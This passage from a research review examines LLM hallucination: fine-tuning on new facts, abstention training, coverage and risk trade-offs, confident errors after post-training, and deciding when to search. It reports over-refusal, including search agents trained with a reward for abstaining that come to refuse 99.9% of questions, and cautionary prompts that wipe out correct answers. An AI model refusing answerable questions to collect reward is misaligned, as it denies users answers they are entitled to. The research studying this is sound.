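Accuracy also fell on types of facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general tendency to answer without stored knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for another explanation. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. They next taught models invented facts about either name-like subjects, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, or random identifiers. The name-like subjects caused substantial forgetting, while the identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. A general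 habit of guessing should have developed in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar subjects. (A model might also learn to guess only about subjects that look like names, which would produce the same difference.)

Penalising the model when its output probabilities drifted from those of an earlier copy reduced the 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones.

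These experiments mostly use questions that a model could answer before fine-tuning, so they show that it can lose access to facts it has learned. They are weaker evidence about how often a model fabricates answers about obscure subjects.

### The price of fewer inventions

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training facts with "I don't know". When half the training facts were known and half unknown, the results at the early stopping point were as follows, per 100 test questions.

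| Training label for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones. This is worthwhile unless losing a correct answer is more than five times as bad as giving a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning can make the trade-off between answering and abstaining much worse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, models that look up information before answering, and gave them a fixed reward for refusing. When training started from scratch, a reward of 0.05 led them to refuse 99.9% of questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an agent that is right less than 5% of the time early in training gets more reward by always refusing, and once it does, training no longer teaches it to answer.

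To compare methods fairly, one has to separate how often a model answers from how well it chooses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use two measures:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

They compared models trained to abstain with selective answering, in which a separate score decides which answers to withhold. Adjusting the cut-off gave both the same coverage, *c*. The risk then has an exact breakdown:

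risk = *r*/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

*r* is the error rate before any abstention, *A* is the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and *D* is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a detector withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong. Then *D* is 0.8, and 16 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, a risk of 23%. If training also corrects four of those 16, the risk falls to 17%, even though the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

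TruthRL rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. On average, 84.3% of its abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for selective answering with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. TruthRL's remaining advantage over selective answering came from better answers.

They therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to withhold doubtful answers. The table gives the average risk over three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

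| Abstention method | Risk of that method | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (a later reinforcement method) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The narrow lead over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, the probe's risk was on average 0.3 points higher than that of the three TruthRL versions tested. The separate probe has a practical advantage, because a developer can change its cut-off at any time. Retraining TruthRL with very different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

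Models that can abstain also still make many errors about obscure subjects. On PopQA, Qwen 2.5 7B trained with TruthRL answered only about 20% of the questions, and 29% of those answers were wrong. The version trained for accuracy and paired with a probe did no better when it answered the same share of questions.

### Confident errors after post-training

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can make errors harder to catch. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The chat models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the base models.

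They also tracked Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model from each stage of training. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Training on example answers | 13.3 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Training on preferences | 21.3 | 2.8 | 12% |
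| Reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 3.8 | 13% |

Post-training therefore made the model more confident whether it was right or wrong, and a confident answer became a weaker sign of correctness.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report a 14-fold increase for Mistral 7B in one place and 26-fold in another, and their breakdowns are inconsistent on whether the base or the chat models are more accurate. They attribute most of the effect to changes in the models' parameters, but the chat format also matters a lot. Removing it cut Llama 3 8B's confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model.

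They trace part of the problem to preference training, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−*βm*))]

where *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and *β* is a constant. The loss keeps falling as *m* grows, so nothing in it tells the model to stop becoming more certain, even about a fact it doesn't know. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on *βm* and lowered it where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the data, this gave Mistral 7B 35% fewer confident errors than the standard method. After one pass the reduction was only 2.4%.

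Hidden states still helped tell right answers from wrong ones when the models' outputs no longer did. Among confident answers, checking whether a chat model gave the same answer across ten samples was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. In a separate test on Mistral 7B after ten passes of preference training, probes on the middle and late layers reached 0.77 to 0.80. The right and wrong answers were to different questions, so part of the probes' score may reflect how hard the questions were.

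Asking for caution in the prompt was an unreliable alternative. Huang and colleagues found that telling Qwen3 8B to say "I do not know" if it was uncertain removed 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident correct answers. The same request removed just 8% of Mistral 7B's confident errors. Asking a Tülu 3 model to review its answers removed nearly all the errors, but also 98% of the correct answers.

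### Deciding when to search

Searching outside text can supply a fact the model lacks, which abstention can't do. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 passages from Wikipedia along with the PopQA questions. The passages helped most with questions about obscure subjects. But for about 10% of the questions, GPT-3 was right without the passage and wrong with it, usually because the search had found an unhelpful one.

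They therefore searched only when the subject's page views were below a cut-off, which they set separately for each relation using questions with known answers. This can beat both always searching and never searching. Suppose half the questions are about popular subjects, and a model gets 60% of those right from memory and 50% with a search. For obscure subjects, it gets 20% right from memory and 40% with a search. Relying on memory gives 40% overall and always searching gives 45%, but searching only for obscure subjects gives 50%, with half as many searches as always searching.

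Apart from the adjustment for the relation, the rule doesn't depend on which fact the question asks for, so it would rarely trigger a search for an obscure fact about Napoleon. Unlike Gottesman and Geva's probe on the subject's name, a probe at the end of the question could take the requested fact into account.

Researchers have used both output probabilities and hidden states to decide when a model should search. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), Jiang, Xu and colleagues had a model draft its next sentence and search if any token had a low probability. *Probing-RAG* (2024), by Baek, Chang and colleagues, uses a probe on intermediate hidden states to decide whether the model needs another search. If chat models assign high probabilities to their errors, the first approach will miss many of those errors, but a probe might still catch some.

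A search can also fail, so the model still needs to abstain when it does not have the answer afterwards. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) trains models on questions with retrieved text. The target is either the correct answer or a refusal, depending on what the model knows. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites evidence that models with access to retrieved text have their own patterns of excessive refusal.

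### Which errors each remedy can reach

The remedies differ most in how they handle errors about familiar subjects.

| Remedy | Fabrication about an obscure subject | Wrong answer from a strong association | Stored fact the model can't recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that withholds answers | Often catches it | Often misses it | Can block the wrong answer but not supply the right one |
| Abstention training | Can replace it with "I don't know" | Often leaves it in place | Can replace the wrong answer with "I don't know" |
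| Search for unpopular subjects | Can correct it if the text exists | Usually doesn't search | Helps only if the subject is obscure |
| Search triggered by a probe | Can correct it if the text exists | Often doesn't search | Can help if the probe predicts failure |

None of these methods reliably catches an error like naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace. Probes and refusal tuning mostly missed this kind of error in tests by Cheang and colleagues. A system that ran a search for every question would probably find the correct answer, Honolulu, but it would also retrieve some passages that lead the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones.
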